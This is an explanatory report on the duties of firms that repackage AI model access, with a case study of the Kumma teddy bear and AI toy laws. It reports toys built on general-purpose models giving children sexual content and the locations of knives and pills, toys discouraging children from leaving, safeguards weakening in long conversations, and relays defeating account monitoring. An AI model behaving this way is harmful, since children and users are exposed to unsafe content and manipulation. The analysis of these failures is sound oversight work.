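# Obligations of firms that repackage access to AI models: wrappers, toolkits, plugins and resellers

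## Who stands between the model company and the user

Firms that repackage access to AI models sell or give away the use of a model that another company trained. A recipe app, a bank's customer-service chatbot and a cloud platform's catalogue may all run on the same model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model company, which trains and serves the model, lets other firms' software send requests to the model through an API, an interface between programs. An intermediary is any party between the model company and the end user that passes on, packages or changes access to the model. Parties closer to the model company are upstream, and those closer to the user are downstream. The law on what intermediaries owe the model company, their own customers and the public is new and scattered, and it covers businesses that have little in common except their position between the model company and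 the user.

Many firms stand between the model company and the user. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found links among about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 makers of large models and using automated searches of news, press releases and company blogs back to November 2022. Roughly half remain after dropping names that appear only once or twice. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the big model makers, so it probably undercounts small app makers and resellers. It also shows that one firm often has several roles. Amazon, for example, trains models, hosts other companies' models and sells applications, and its duties may differ with each role.

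### Kinds of intermediary

The most familiar kind is the wrapper, a product whose main capability comes from another firm's model. One example is Duck.ai, the chat service of the search company DuckDuckGo. A much larger one is Microsoft's Copilot, which *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives as an example of a system running on OpenAI's GPT. A wrapper can also be a physical product, such as the Kumma teddy bear, whose makers put a general-purpose model inside it.

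Developers seldom write all of a wrapper's code. They use toolkits, which are software libraries. LiteLLM, for example, lets a program call models from many companies in one format. A plugin connects a model to a tool or data source. Many plugins follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. One of them, postmark-mcp, let AI agents send email through the Postmark service.

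A gateway, such as OpenRouter, forwards requests to one of several models, so an app maker can switch between OpenAI and Anthropic without opening an account with each. An authorised reseller sells access with the model company's permission, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does through Bedrock, its platform for hosted models. Unauthorised resellers are usually relays, which forward their customers' requests through a pool of accounts. Relays sell access to Claude and GPT.

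The categories overlap. LiteLLM can also run as a gateway, and OpenRouter has a chat page of its own.

### One request, there and back

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a recipe app what to cook. The message goes first to the app maker's server, where the app maker can read, store, rewrite or drop it. The app maker usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see and that takes precedence over what the user types. Here the app maker might use it to limit the model to healthy recipes. The model company may have placed its own instructions above the app maker's, and other firms in the chain can add more. Each firm sees only the instructions it wrote. Users can't rely on asking the model what the system prompt contains, because some firms instruct it to keep the prompt confidential.

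These unseen additions can change the model's answer. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models who their audience was, using 50 demographic descriptions, in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six described social groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. The models date from the Claude 3.5 generation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models. Whatever the model's age, no party can see the full instructions.

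The request passes through the toolkit before it leaves the app maker's server. The toolkit's developers normally don't receive the request, because their code runs on that server. But the code handles the full text and often the API key, the secret string that identifies the paying account. Anyone who can change the code can read, alter or block the request.

The gateway comes next, if there is one. Sending traffic through it takes very little work. Vercel, a web-hosting company with its own gateway, publishes sample code that uses Anthropic's code library with a changed server address to reach an OpenAI model. The gateway can read each request, even if it doesn't store it. OpenRouter stores no prompts or answers by default, and offers a 1% discount to customers who let it use theirs. But it screens every request in transit for child sexual abuse material, keeps what it flags where the law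 requires, and sorts a small sample of prompts by category. For some models, OpenRouter or the firm serving the model may also retain any request to prevent abuse.

The request may go from the gateway to a cloud host instead of the model company's own servers. On Bedrock, the model runs inside AWS, in accounts that the model company cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The host can read the traffic, at least by machine, and keeps some of it for the most capable models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of October 2026, AWS held all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff could review what automated classifiers flagged. Customers eligible for a special Anthropic programme were exempt until the end of the year. For most OpenAI models, AWS held only flagged traffic. AWS did not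 send any of the held traffic to the model companies. AWS can also suspend a customer that breaks AWS's terms or the model company's.

When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers initially had to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that within days Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the model from all users, citing a US export-control directive. A model company can therefore cut off service on a host even when it cannot read the traffic.

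The model receives everything the chain has assembled and can decline to answer. It may also call a plugin, for example to look up supermarket prices. The plugin's operator receives whatever the model sends, and the model reads the text that the plugin returns. Data sent to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention rules, as OpenAI warns its customers. The answer then goes back through the same chain, where each party can read, change or withhold it.

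### Four layers of safeguards

Safeguards, the measures that keep a model from causing harm, sit at different points between the model company and the user. Some are behaviours trained into the model itself, such as declining to help with a weapon, and these apply whether a wrapper, a gateway or a relay sends the request. Intermediaries and customers can still weaken them, because an intermediary's system prompt shapes how the model behaves and a customer's further training can change the model itself.

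The second layer is the filters that the model company runs on requests and answers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that, for GPT-5 and later models, classifiers sort each request by risk. If a developer's organisation repeatedly hits the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation. It can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. These filters cover anything that reaches OpenAI's servers, however many intermediaries it passes through. On a cloud host, somebody else has to run them. AWS says that Bedrock "may use" automated abuse detection, which leaves AWS considerable freedom to decide whether to do so.

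The third layer, account monitoring, looks for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that filters are not enough because the most sophisticated misuse spreads its tasks over several sessions and accounts, so a check that discards each exchange after examining it will miss the pattern. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's earlier systems. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) mentions a case from Anthropic's threat reports: in an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

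Intermediaries disrupt this layer more than the first two. A wrapper with a million users may look to the model company like one customer. OpenAI addresses this with the safety identifier, a scrambled code for each end user that the app attaches to every request, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole app. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it, and relies on the app maker to stop a blocked person from opening a new account. Vercel's gateway passes the identifier on. DuckDuckGo, in contrast, promotes Duck.ai as sending requests to model companies anonymously, which protects users' privacy but also prevents the model company from linking one person's requests. A relay has a similar effect without the model company's consent, because it mixes strangers' traffic in accounts that belong to none of them.

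Large customers have pressed for zero data retention, meaning that the model company keeps no copy of prompts or answers. In June 2026 Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models, including for many customers who reached them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, automated systems search it for patterns, and warnings go to the customer's security team. No Anthropic employee reads the conversations. Pogorelec reports that the cloud provider operates the safeguards on Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages. Anthropic designed the controls to work the same way however customers reach the models, but who runs them and who acts on a warning vary. Some customers are themselves intermediaries, such as Cognition, which sells coding agents. If a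 warning concerns such a firm's own paying users, the firm has to decide what to do about them.

The last layer of safeguards, such as age checks, limits on topics and human review of risky answers, is in the app and exists only if the app maker builds it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points developers to a free moderation service that screens text for harmful content, but leaves it to them to call it.

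### Where the duties come from

An app can work without its maker sending identifiers or screening messages, so any obligation to do either must come from outside the technology. There are four main sources.

An app maker's most direct obligations come from contract. It accepts the terms of whoever sells it access, and those terms may require it to impose the model company's rules on its own customers (a pass-through term). A firm that buys through a cloud host has a contract with the host and, as Schnurr notes, may have none with the company that trained the model. Contracts bind only the parties to them, so a third party harmed by an app can seldom sue under one.

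Statutes apply whether or not anyone agrees to them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, assigns duties by role, including the provider, who puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses one professionally. Its fines go to the state, however, and Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that they do not compensate people harmed by AI.

Liability law decides who must compensate people after they have been harmed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective components and software. A supplier far up the chain may therefore be liable to a person it has never dealt with.

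Professional security practice is the loosest source of obligations. It consists of what competent engineers routinely do, such as keeping API keys secret, checking the code they import, and passing on a user identifier where the model company asks for one. No regulator enforces these habits in their own right. They can still have legal force, because a contract may incorporate them and a court deciding whether a firm was negligent will consider what a careful firm would have done.

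### Dividing responsibility when nobody sees the whole

Whatever its source, a duty is hard to assign when one firm has the knowledge and another has the means to act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by Microsoft, describes this split. Model developers know their models' limits and common failures but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular job are often smaller and less expert, yet they work where the harm occurs. Users know their own purposes but may not know about failures that a firm upstream has already found. Firms keep some of this knowledge secret for commercial reasons. Nobody knows about some other risks, because they arise only when different firms' components are combined. Teichmann adds that a business using a closed model through an API cannot realistically explain how the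 model works inside.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another.

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing responsibility. Under the control principle, whoever governs part of the design or use must prevent the harm that part can do. The model company governs training, while the app maker chooses the users and tasks. The foreseeability principle places a duty on whoever can foresee the harm. A model company can expect attempts to write malware with its model, and the seller of a hiring tool should expect discrimination. Under the benefit principle, as in "polluter pays", those who profit bear a share of the cost. The capability principle assigns duties to those with the means and skill to carry them out. For example, only the model company can retrain a model that leaks personal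 data, and only a hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients.

Teichmann applies the principles to the accuracy of a high-risk system, where they agree: the model company discloses known limits, the firm that builds the system tests it for the task, and the deployer monitors it in use. A gateway is a harder case. Its operator can read and block every request and earns a fee on each, which supports heavy duties, but has little idea what the apps behind those requests are for, which supports lighter ones. Teichmann gives no formal order of priority, but advises asking, in grey areas, who controls the feature in question and who can fix it, which puts control and capability ahead of the other two principles.

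Reed and colleagues would similarly divide responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity for prevention. They do not count profit as a factor, and they keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the AI. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. Under a strict version of that test, nearly everyone in a chain like the recipe app's could escape responsibility. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry about the opposite error. They note that American software companies have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who had no practical control over the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* likewise holds that owning a finished system does not in itself make a firm responsible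 for layers it cannot control.

All of these proposals rely on control, but how much control each firm has is partly a matter of choice. DuckDuckGo chose to hide its users from the model companies, and a bank that insists on zero data retention limits what its supplier can see. If duties simply followed control, a firm could avoid them by arranging to know less. OpenAI's terms address one version of this problem. A customer that takes its content out of OpenAI's monitoring logs becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

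## The Kumma teddy bear: a toy built on a general-purpose model

Kumma is a stuffed teddy bear with a microphone and a speaker zipped inside. FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, sold it for $99 in 2025 and ran it on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. When a child spoke, the bear sent the words over the internet and played the model's reply aloud. OpenAI doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use its models, but it sells access to firms that make products for children and expects those firms to make the products safe.

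In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, reported that Kumma would discuss sex in detail and tell users where to look for knives. FoloToy had put GPT-4o, a model meant for older users, into a toy with too few safeguards. Nothing suggests that the company had altered the model.

### PIRG's tests

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), PIRG bought four talking toys. One, Robot MINI, couldn't hold an internet connection long enough to test. That left FoloToy's Kumma, Curio's Grok and Miko 3. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma. Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of that name, is for ages 3 to 12, and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a screen, is for ages 5 to 10.

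The researchers asked each toy where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. For these questions they set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma, mostly on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous household objects | Refused most questions, but gave a place to look for plastic bags | Refused most, but gave places for plastic bags and matches | Gave places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
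| Mature topics, early in a conversation | Changed the subject | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Mature topics, after ten minutes or more | Kept to its limits | Kept too little of the conversation for a long exchange to develop | Discussed many sexual topics in detail |

Kumma's answers changed most as conversations grew longer. In one conversation, a researcher talked about a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date, then used one sexual term. The bear explained it, gave more detail when asked, and ended its answers with questions that invited the researcher to continue. In longer sessions, it brought up sexual themes that the researcher hadn't mentioned. OpenAI had described the underlying weakness in August 2025, when it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

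One of Kumma's best-known answers, a step-by-step explanation of how to light a match, came from Mistral Large, a model made by the French company Mistral, rather than from OpenAI's model. FoloToy let customers change the bear's model on a web page, and PIRG's researchers had done so. Later accounts omit the switch. The incident record in the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o, whose answers in PIRG's tests covered only where to find matches.

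The same record treats the case as direct harm to children, though PIRG's evidence consists of conversations with adult researchers. Murray and colleagues call the answers a sample, because the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions, and they think a child would be unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. The tests show that the bear could say these things and that anyone who bought one could find this out with some patience, but they don't show how often it happened in homes.

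Comparing Kumma with the other toys is useful because they may have had the same supplier. Curio's privacy notice lists OpenAI and the search company Perplexity among the firms that may receive a child's information. If Curio's rocket also ran on an OpenAI model, much of the difference between it and Kumma came from the toymakers' own work. PIRG couldn't confirm which models Curio and Miko used, so this remains an inference. Kumma was not an isolated case. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, judged 27% of the toy outputs it tested inappropriate, and found gaps where firms had added child safety measures after the fact.

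### The suspension and the return to sale

OpenAI suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies" within days of PIRG's report, according to OpenAI's statement in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy at first withdrew only Kumma. According to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, it announced an audit of the model's safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children. It then told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products.

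The withdrawal lasted about a week. In late November FoloToy began selling the toys again after what it called "a full week of rigorous review", according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. PIRG tested the bear again for a second report in December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. Better filters or a different model could explain the improvement.

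Reports differ about which model that was. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Futurism opened the web page where customers choose the bear's model and found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the list. Both reports can be true, because the bear's default model need not be the only one customers can choose. Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so its name doesn't identify the underlying model.

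The GPT-5.1 listing is harder to reconcile with the suspension. When PIRG asked about it for a study published in March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, and OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* gives possible explanations: FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In that last case the label was wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model. FoloToy could also have bought access through another intermediary. The evidence shows at most that the bear moved to Coze by default. It is unknown whether any customer's bear used GPT-5.1.

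OpenAI can close an account, but it can't easily tell whether the firm behind it has regained access another way. It had a similar difficulty with Alilo, another toymaker. OpenAI told reporters in December that it had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain, but Alilo could have reached the models through a contractor's account or a gateway.

### How a wrapper weakens a model's safeguards

A general-purpose model has to answer adults' questions about sex, drugs and kitchen knives, so its training can't rule those topics out. Much of what Kumma said would be unremarkable in a conversation between adults. The model in a toy usually works from a transcript, and unless the toymaker's instructions say that the listener is a small child, it has little other evidence of the listener's age. A toy can therefore lack much of the protection that the model company's own app gives its users, even if the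 toymaker hasn't changed the model.

The instructions also give the toy a character. According to Kaspersky's *Knives, kinks, and shooters*, PIRG's December report found that manufacturers set up these toys to play a child's best friend. All three toys in the November tests tried to prolong the conversation. Kumma asked follow-up questions, which helped move the long sessions from one sexual topic to the next. Miko 3 sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving, and when one asked how it would feel if they left, it said "very sad". A character designed to hold a child's attention can work against an instruction to drop a subject.

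Filtering also depends on the toymaker. Some model companies let developers choose how strictly to filter sexual or violent text, and a setting that suits a novelist's writing tool is wrong for a teddy bear. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives developers tools to detect harmful content, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toymakers had to use these tools or were using them. Toymakers can also add their own checks. A Google case study seems to imply that Miko uses Gemini, Google's model, to help screen what its robots say.

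FoloToy's menu of models made all this harder. Each model refused different requests, so tests of the bear on GPT-4o would reveal little about how it behaved on Mistral Large, and a company that offers five models needs to test its product with each one.

An age setting lets the toymaker give a five-year-old stricter limits than a twelve-year-old, though it is a modest safeguard because whoever sets up the toy can enter any age. Kumma had no age setting, and so no ready way to distinguish between the two. The model company's own age rules don't solve this problem, because they govern who may open an account, and a child doesn't open one to use the bear.

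Long conversations need their own tests. A model doesn't store a conversation by itself, so the app normally resends the earlier exchanges with each new message and controls how much of them the model receives. Miko 3 seemed to send almost nothing. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked for it back, the robot couldn't repeat it. This makes the robot a dull companion but leaves little room for a conversation to drift. A toymaker that tested Kumma only with single questions would have seen it give a cautious answer and change the subject. The failures began later in the conversation, which many checklists don't test.

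Speech recognition errors can also bypass a safeguard. Even with the age set to 5, Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the abbreviated name of a shooting game for players 17 and over, and began to talk about the game.

### Who gets access

PIRG's March 2026 study, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, shifted the focus from the toys to the companies that sell access to the models. Its researchers signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. According to da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they gave their company's name as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which might have led the providers to ask questions.

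Landymore reports that four of the five companies asked only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. As Landymore describes it, the test measured how quickly a stranger can get started rather than how the finished bears behave.

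The study also found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors. Da Costa puts the number of toys linked to ChatGPT at more than 20. These are marketing claims and may be untrue, as FoloToy's GPT-5.1 listing shows. Even so, the model companies could have found them with an ordinary web search.

OpenAI responded to the study by saying that it has strict policies to protect minors, that every developer using its API must uphold them, and that it acts against those who don't. It also said it runs classifiers to help detect harm to minors. RJ Cross, a co-author of both PIRG studies, replied that it makes no sense for a company without a child-safe chatbot of its own to let anyone with a credit card build one from the same technology. Cross said the companies are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties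 and walking away".

OpenAI did enforce its rules, as it claims, when it suspended FoloToy, but only after an outside group had bought the bear, tested it and published the results. Cross's argument overlooks the first study's finding that a toymaker can restrict a general-purpose model in ways that aren't possible for a chatbot meant for the whole public, as Curio and Miko had largely done for sexual content. Selling to toymakers is not absurd in itself, but the arrangement is weak because nobody checks whether a particular toymaker has restricted the model.

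Asking developers at sign-up whether their product is for children would not stop those who lie, but it would have been enough to identify a firm like FoloToy, which sold its bear openly and advertised it as powered by GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they're making a product for children. The company could then ask for test results before launch or watch those accounts more closely. A developer who answered falsely would also find it hard to claim ignorance afterwards.

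### What each firm could have known

FoloToy had the most control over the bear and could most easily have discovered its bad answers. It chose the model, the character and the customers, and it could have tested the bear by talking to it for an hour before selling it. Unlike some competitors, it did not claim on its website to have robust safeguards. Teichmann's four principles (control, foreseeability, benefit and capability) all place responsibility on FoloToy first. The quick repair also counts against the company, because if a week's work was enough to remove the worst answers, it could have done that work before launch.

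OpenAI knew more than FoloToy about the model but less about the bear. About three months before PIRG's report, it had published a statement about the model's weakness in long conversations, and a toymaker that read the statement would have known to test for it. OpenAI could also see the bear's requests, though a transcript doesn't show that the speaker is a young child. FoloToy's instructions to the model probably described a children's toy, and OpenAI's servers received those instructions with every message. Whether OpenAI's classifiers flagged any of Kumma's conversations before November is not public.

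Mistral's part in the case attracted much less attention, although its model produced the match instructions. OpenAI's suspension could not block access to Mistral's model. A toymaker with several model suppliers can lose one and keep using the others, so one model company's enforcement protects children only from its own model.

Parents were the least able to find out which model a toy used. Curio named its suppliers in the fine print of its privacy notice, and neither Miko 3's packaging nor its product page identified a model. A parent who had read about GPT-4o's weaknesses therefore couldn't have used that knowledge when choosing a toy in a shop.

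### Laws on AI toys

In September 2025, before PIRG published its first report, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect young people. In January 2026 the campaign group Fairplay published *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, along with a letter asking six toymakers, including FoloToy, to be open about design, data and safety testing.

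In March, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys unfairly and deceptively (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). Mattel had announced a partnership with OpenAI the year before. The senators' letter also cites PIRG's finding that some toys collected children's data without the consent required by the federal children's privacy law (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

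State legislatures moved faster than Congress. By June 2026 the California Senate had passed a bill similar to New York's proposed ban on AI toys, while a bill in Maryland had died (Pluribus News, *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*). In September California's governor signed a group of child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Such limits would address long sessions, in which Kumma did worst. New York followed in October with a law that makes companies block certain chatbot features for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Toymakers set up their products to do something close to this.

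New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the toy ban on November 24, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports that her office cited a consumer watchdog's tests of toys for ages 3 to 12. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids anyone to make, distribute, hold for sale or sell a children's toy with a built-in AI companion. It takes effect on the ninetieth day after signing, in February 2027, so shops could still sell the toys over Christmas.

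The prohibition covers more firms than the penalties do. The state's attorney general may seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, but only from an "operator", meaning whoever operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. FoloToy would fit that definition. A shop that only stocks the bear fits it less well, as does a company whose model the toymaker uses through an API, although a court could read "provides" broadly. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, which matters when the evidence comes from researchers' conversations with the toy.

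With a ban, the state doesn't have to decide how much testing is enough or which firm should do it. But a ban also removes carefully made toys, and Murray and colleagues themselves cite research in which chatbots helped young children learn English. The bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, presented it as a pause for study. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* describes a task force of state agencies that would examine the risks while the toys were off the market. The Act's text sets a five-year expiry date but doesn't create the task force.

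## How model companies' terms bind the firms that build on them

OpenAI could cut off FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, because API customers agree to OpenAI's terms when they open an account. Any firm that builds on a hosted model accepts a similar set of documents: a main agreement on payment and liability, a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, and extra terms for particular products. The model company writes them all and can change them. Anthropic's changes normally take effect 30 days after it posts them, and a customer that objects can leave at any time.

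### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Usage Policy* apply to app makers that use Claude. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists effective dates of June 17, 2025 for the terms (*Anthropic Commercial Terms*) and November 12, 2026 for the policy (*Anthropic API Usage Policy*).

OpenAI's Services Agreement took its current form on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The clauses on resale and end users are the same in the May 2025 version and in the version for US government agencies (OpenAI, 2026), dated April 30, so the January update probably left them unchanged. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) date from November 13, and its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20.

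| | Anthropic | OpenAI (main agreement: May 2025 text unless dated) |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Only with Anthropic's express approval | No resale or lease of accounts. Since November 2026, platforms that give others direct access to models need prior approval |
| Who answers for end users | The customer, for all activity under its account | The customer, including for people who use its app |
| Rules that reach end users | Usage Policy, regional policy and product terms | The customer must not permit users to break the law or OpenAI's policies |
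| What users must learn | That answers may be false; that a consumer chatbot is an AI | That speech from its Prompt-to-Voice feature is AI-generated (November 2026) |
| Regional limits | Supported countries only, with an ownership test | The customer answers for compliance with sanctions and export controls (January 2026) |
| Checks on the customer | Must answer reasonable requests about its identity and use | Must keep its account information accurate |
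| Grounds for suspension | Suspected breach by the customer or its users, an attack, a legal bar, a vendor's withdrawal or a material rise in cost | Breach, legal requirement or security emergency |
| Indemnity from the model company | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims over its inputs or over prohibited uses | Claims over its app, its content or prohibited uses |

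An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages, and the one OpenAI requires is the harsher of the two for an app maker. Under the May 2025 text, a customer must cover any outside claim related to its app, even if the customer broke no rule. If a family had sued OpenAI over something Kumma told a child, a toymaker on those standard terms would have had to pay for OpenAI's defence. Both companies cap most liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. A small firm could therefore owe far more than it spent on the model, although the model company could recover only what the firm can pay.

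OpenAI also uses its indemnity to give app makers a financial reason to turn on safety tools they could otherwise leave off. The indemnity doesn't cover a copyright claim over the model's output if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or failed to use a relevant filter or safety feature.

Anthropic's regional restrictions depend on ownership as well as location. According to Plushcap's summary, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic now bars companies that are more than 50% owned by entities in restricted regions such as China, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that such companies had been gaining access through foreign subsidiaries and that their governments could compel them to share data. App makers also may not give their users access in breach of the regional policy,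 so in principle they need to know where those users are and, for business customers, who owns them.

The November 2021 version of Google's general API terms restricts resale in a similar way. Developers may not sublicense an API or offer others a product that works substantially like it, and they must require their users to comply with Google's terms.

Buying through a cloud host adds a second set of rules. Under Anthropic's terms for Amazon Bedrock, in a copy saved by January 2025, the agreement is between Anthropic and the cloud customer, so the buyer has a direct contract with the company that trained the model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require the customer to follow the host's policies and pay the host, and they disclaim responsibility for the host's platform. Amazon and Anthropic can therefore each cut off a recipe app that uses Claude through Bedrock, and a promise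 from one doesn't bind the other.

### Building a product or reselling the model

SitePoint, a website for web developers, warned that Anthropic's terms "threaten to collapse" the wrapper business. It considered products acceptable if Claude is one feature among others, but non-compliant if they do little more than forward customers' requests to Claude using the product maker's own API key. It advised the makers of non-compliant products to have each customer supply a key instead.

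That warning is broader than Anthropic's own pages support. The first clause of the Commercial Terms lets a customer use Claude "to power products and services Customer makes available" to its own users. On its *Legal and compliance* page, which covers its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic tells developers who build products to use API keys.

SitePoint confused two kinds of credential. The owner of an API key pays for each request made with it, while a subscription login gives one person ordinary use of Anthropic's own apps for a fixed monthly price. Anthropic forbids developers to run their users' requests through subscription logins, and SitePoint applied that ban to API keys. Its remedy could also cause trouble with OpenAI, whose May 2025 agreement forbids customers to transfer API keys to a third party, because pasting a key into somebody else's app looks a lot like a transfer.

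SitePoint was right that Anthropic restricts resale and that the boundary between a product and resale is blurry, since the Commercial Terms don't define reselling. A legal research tool with its own database is plainly a product, while a page that only forwards the user's text to the model is closer to resale, even if it is well designed.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has required its prior approval for anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties directly access its models. This covers a gateway such as OpenRouter. An app that only uses the models to power its features, such as a recipe app, doesn't need approval. Duck.ai, which offers a plain chat window for several companies' models, is harder to classify because the policy doesn't explain what "directly" means.

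The rule partly revives OpenAI's old practice of approving apps before launch. According to the changelog in its usage policies, the company reviewed apps in early 2022, stopped making developers wait for approval that October, and replaced registration with monitoring in November. Intermediaries that sell or pass on access now need prior approval again, but a toymaker could still launch a talking toy without it.

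Anthropic's rule for Claude Code is nearly the opposite of its rule for the API. A firm may run Claude Code inside a product, such as a hosted coding platform, but may not pay for or resell its users' Claude usage. Each user must sign in with their own credentials and pay Anthropic or a cloud host directly. The firm must also leave the program unmodified and keep every sign-in method working. A company that counts as an ordinary app maker under the API terms would therefore be a forbidden reseller if it handled Claude Code the same way.

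### How a rule travels down a chain

Suppose a letting agency builds a tenant-screening app on Knack, a platform for making business software without code, and sells the app to landlords. The app uses Claude to rank applicants. Anthropic's Usage Policy treats this as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the ranking before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI helped produce it. That rule has to be in three contracts: Anthropic's with Knack, Knack's with the agency, and the agency's with the landlord. The applicant, whom the rule protects, may have no contract with any of these companies.

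Knack lists the policies that apply to its AI features, including nine documents from five companies for its AI support feature alone (Knack, 2026). The agency would have to read the relevant ones, notice the housing rule and add it to its own terms. If it doesn't, a landlord who rejects applicants based on the model's output has broken no promise to the agency. Anthropic states that its policy covers the end users of products built on Claude, but a landlord who has never agreed to that policy probably has no contract with Anthropic either.

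Anthropic would still have a claim against its own customer. Most so-called pass-through terms make the customer responsible for its users' behaviour without requiring it to copy any particular wording. Knack would be responsible for the landlord's conduct even if nobody had told the landlord about the rule. A missing clause prevents Knack or the agency from holding the landlord to the same standard.

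OpenAI's rule on synthetic voices is a pass-through term in the strict sense. A customer that uses the Prompt-to-Voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not deliberately remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and must require its own users to do the same. But even this clause doesn't expressly require those users to impose the same duties on the firms they supply.

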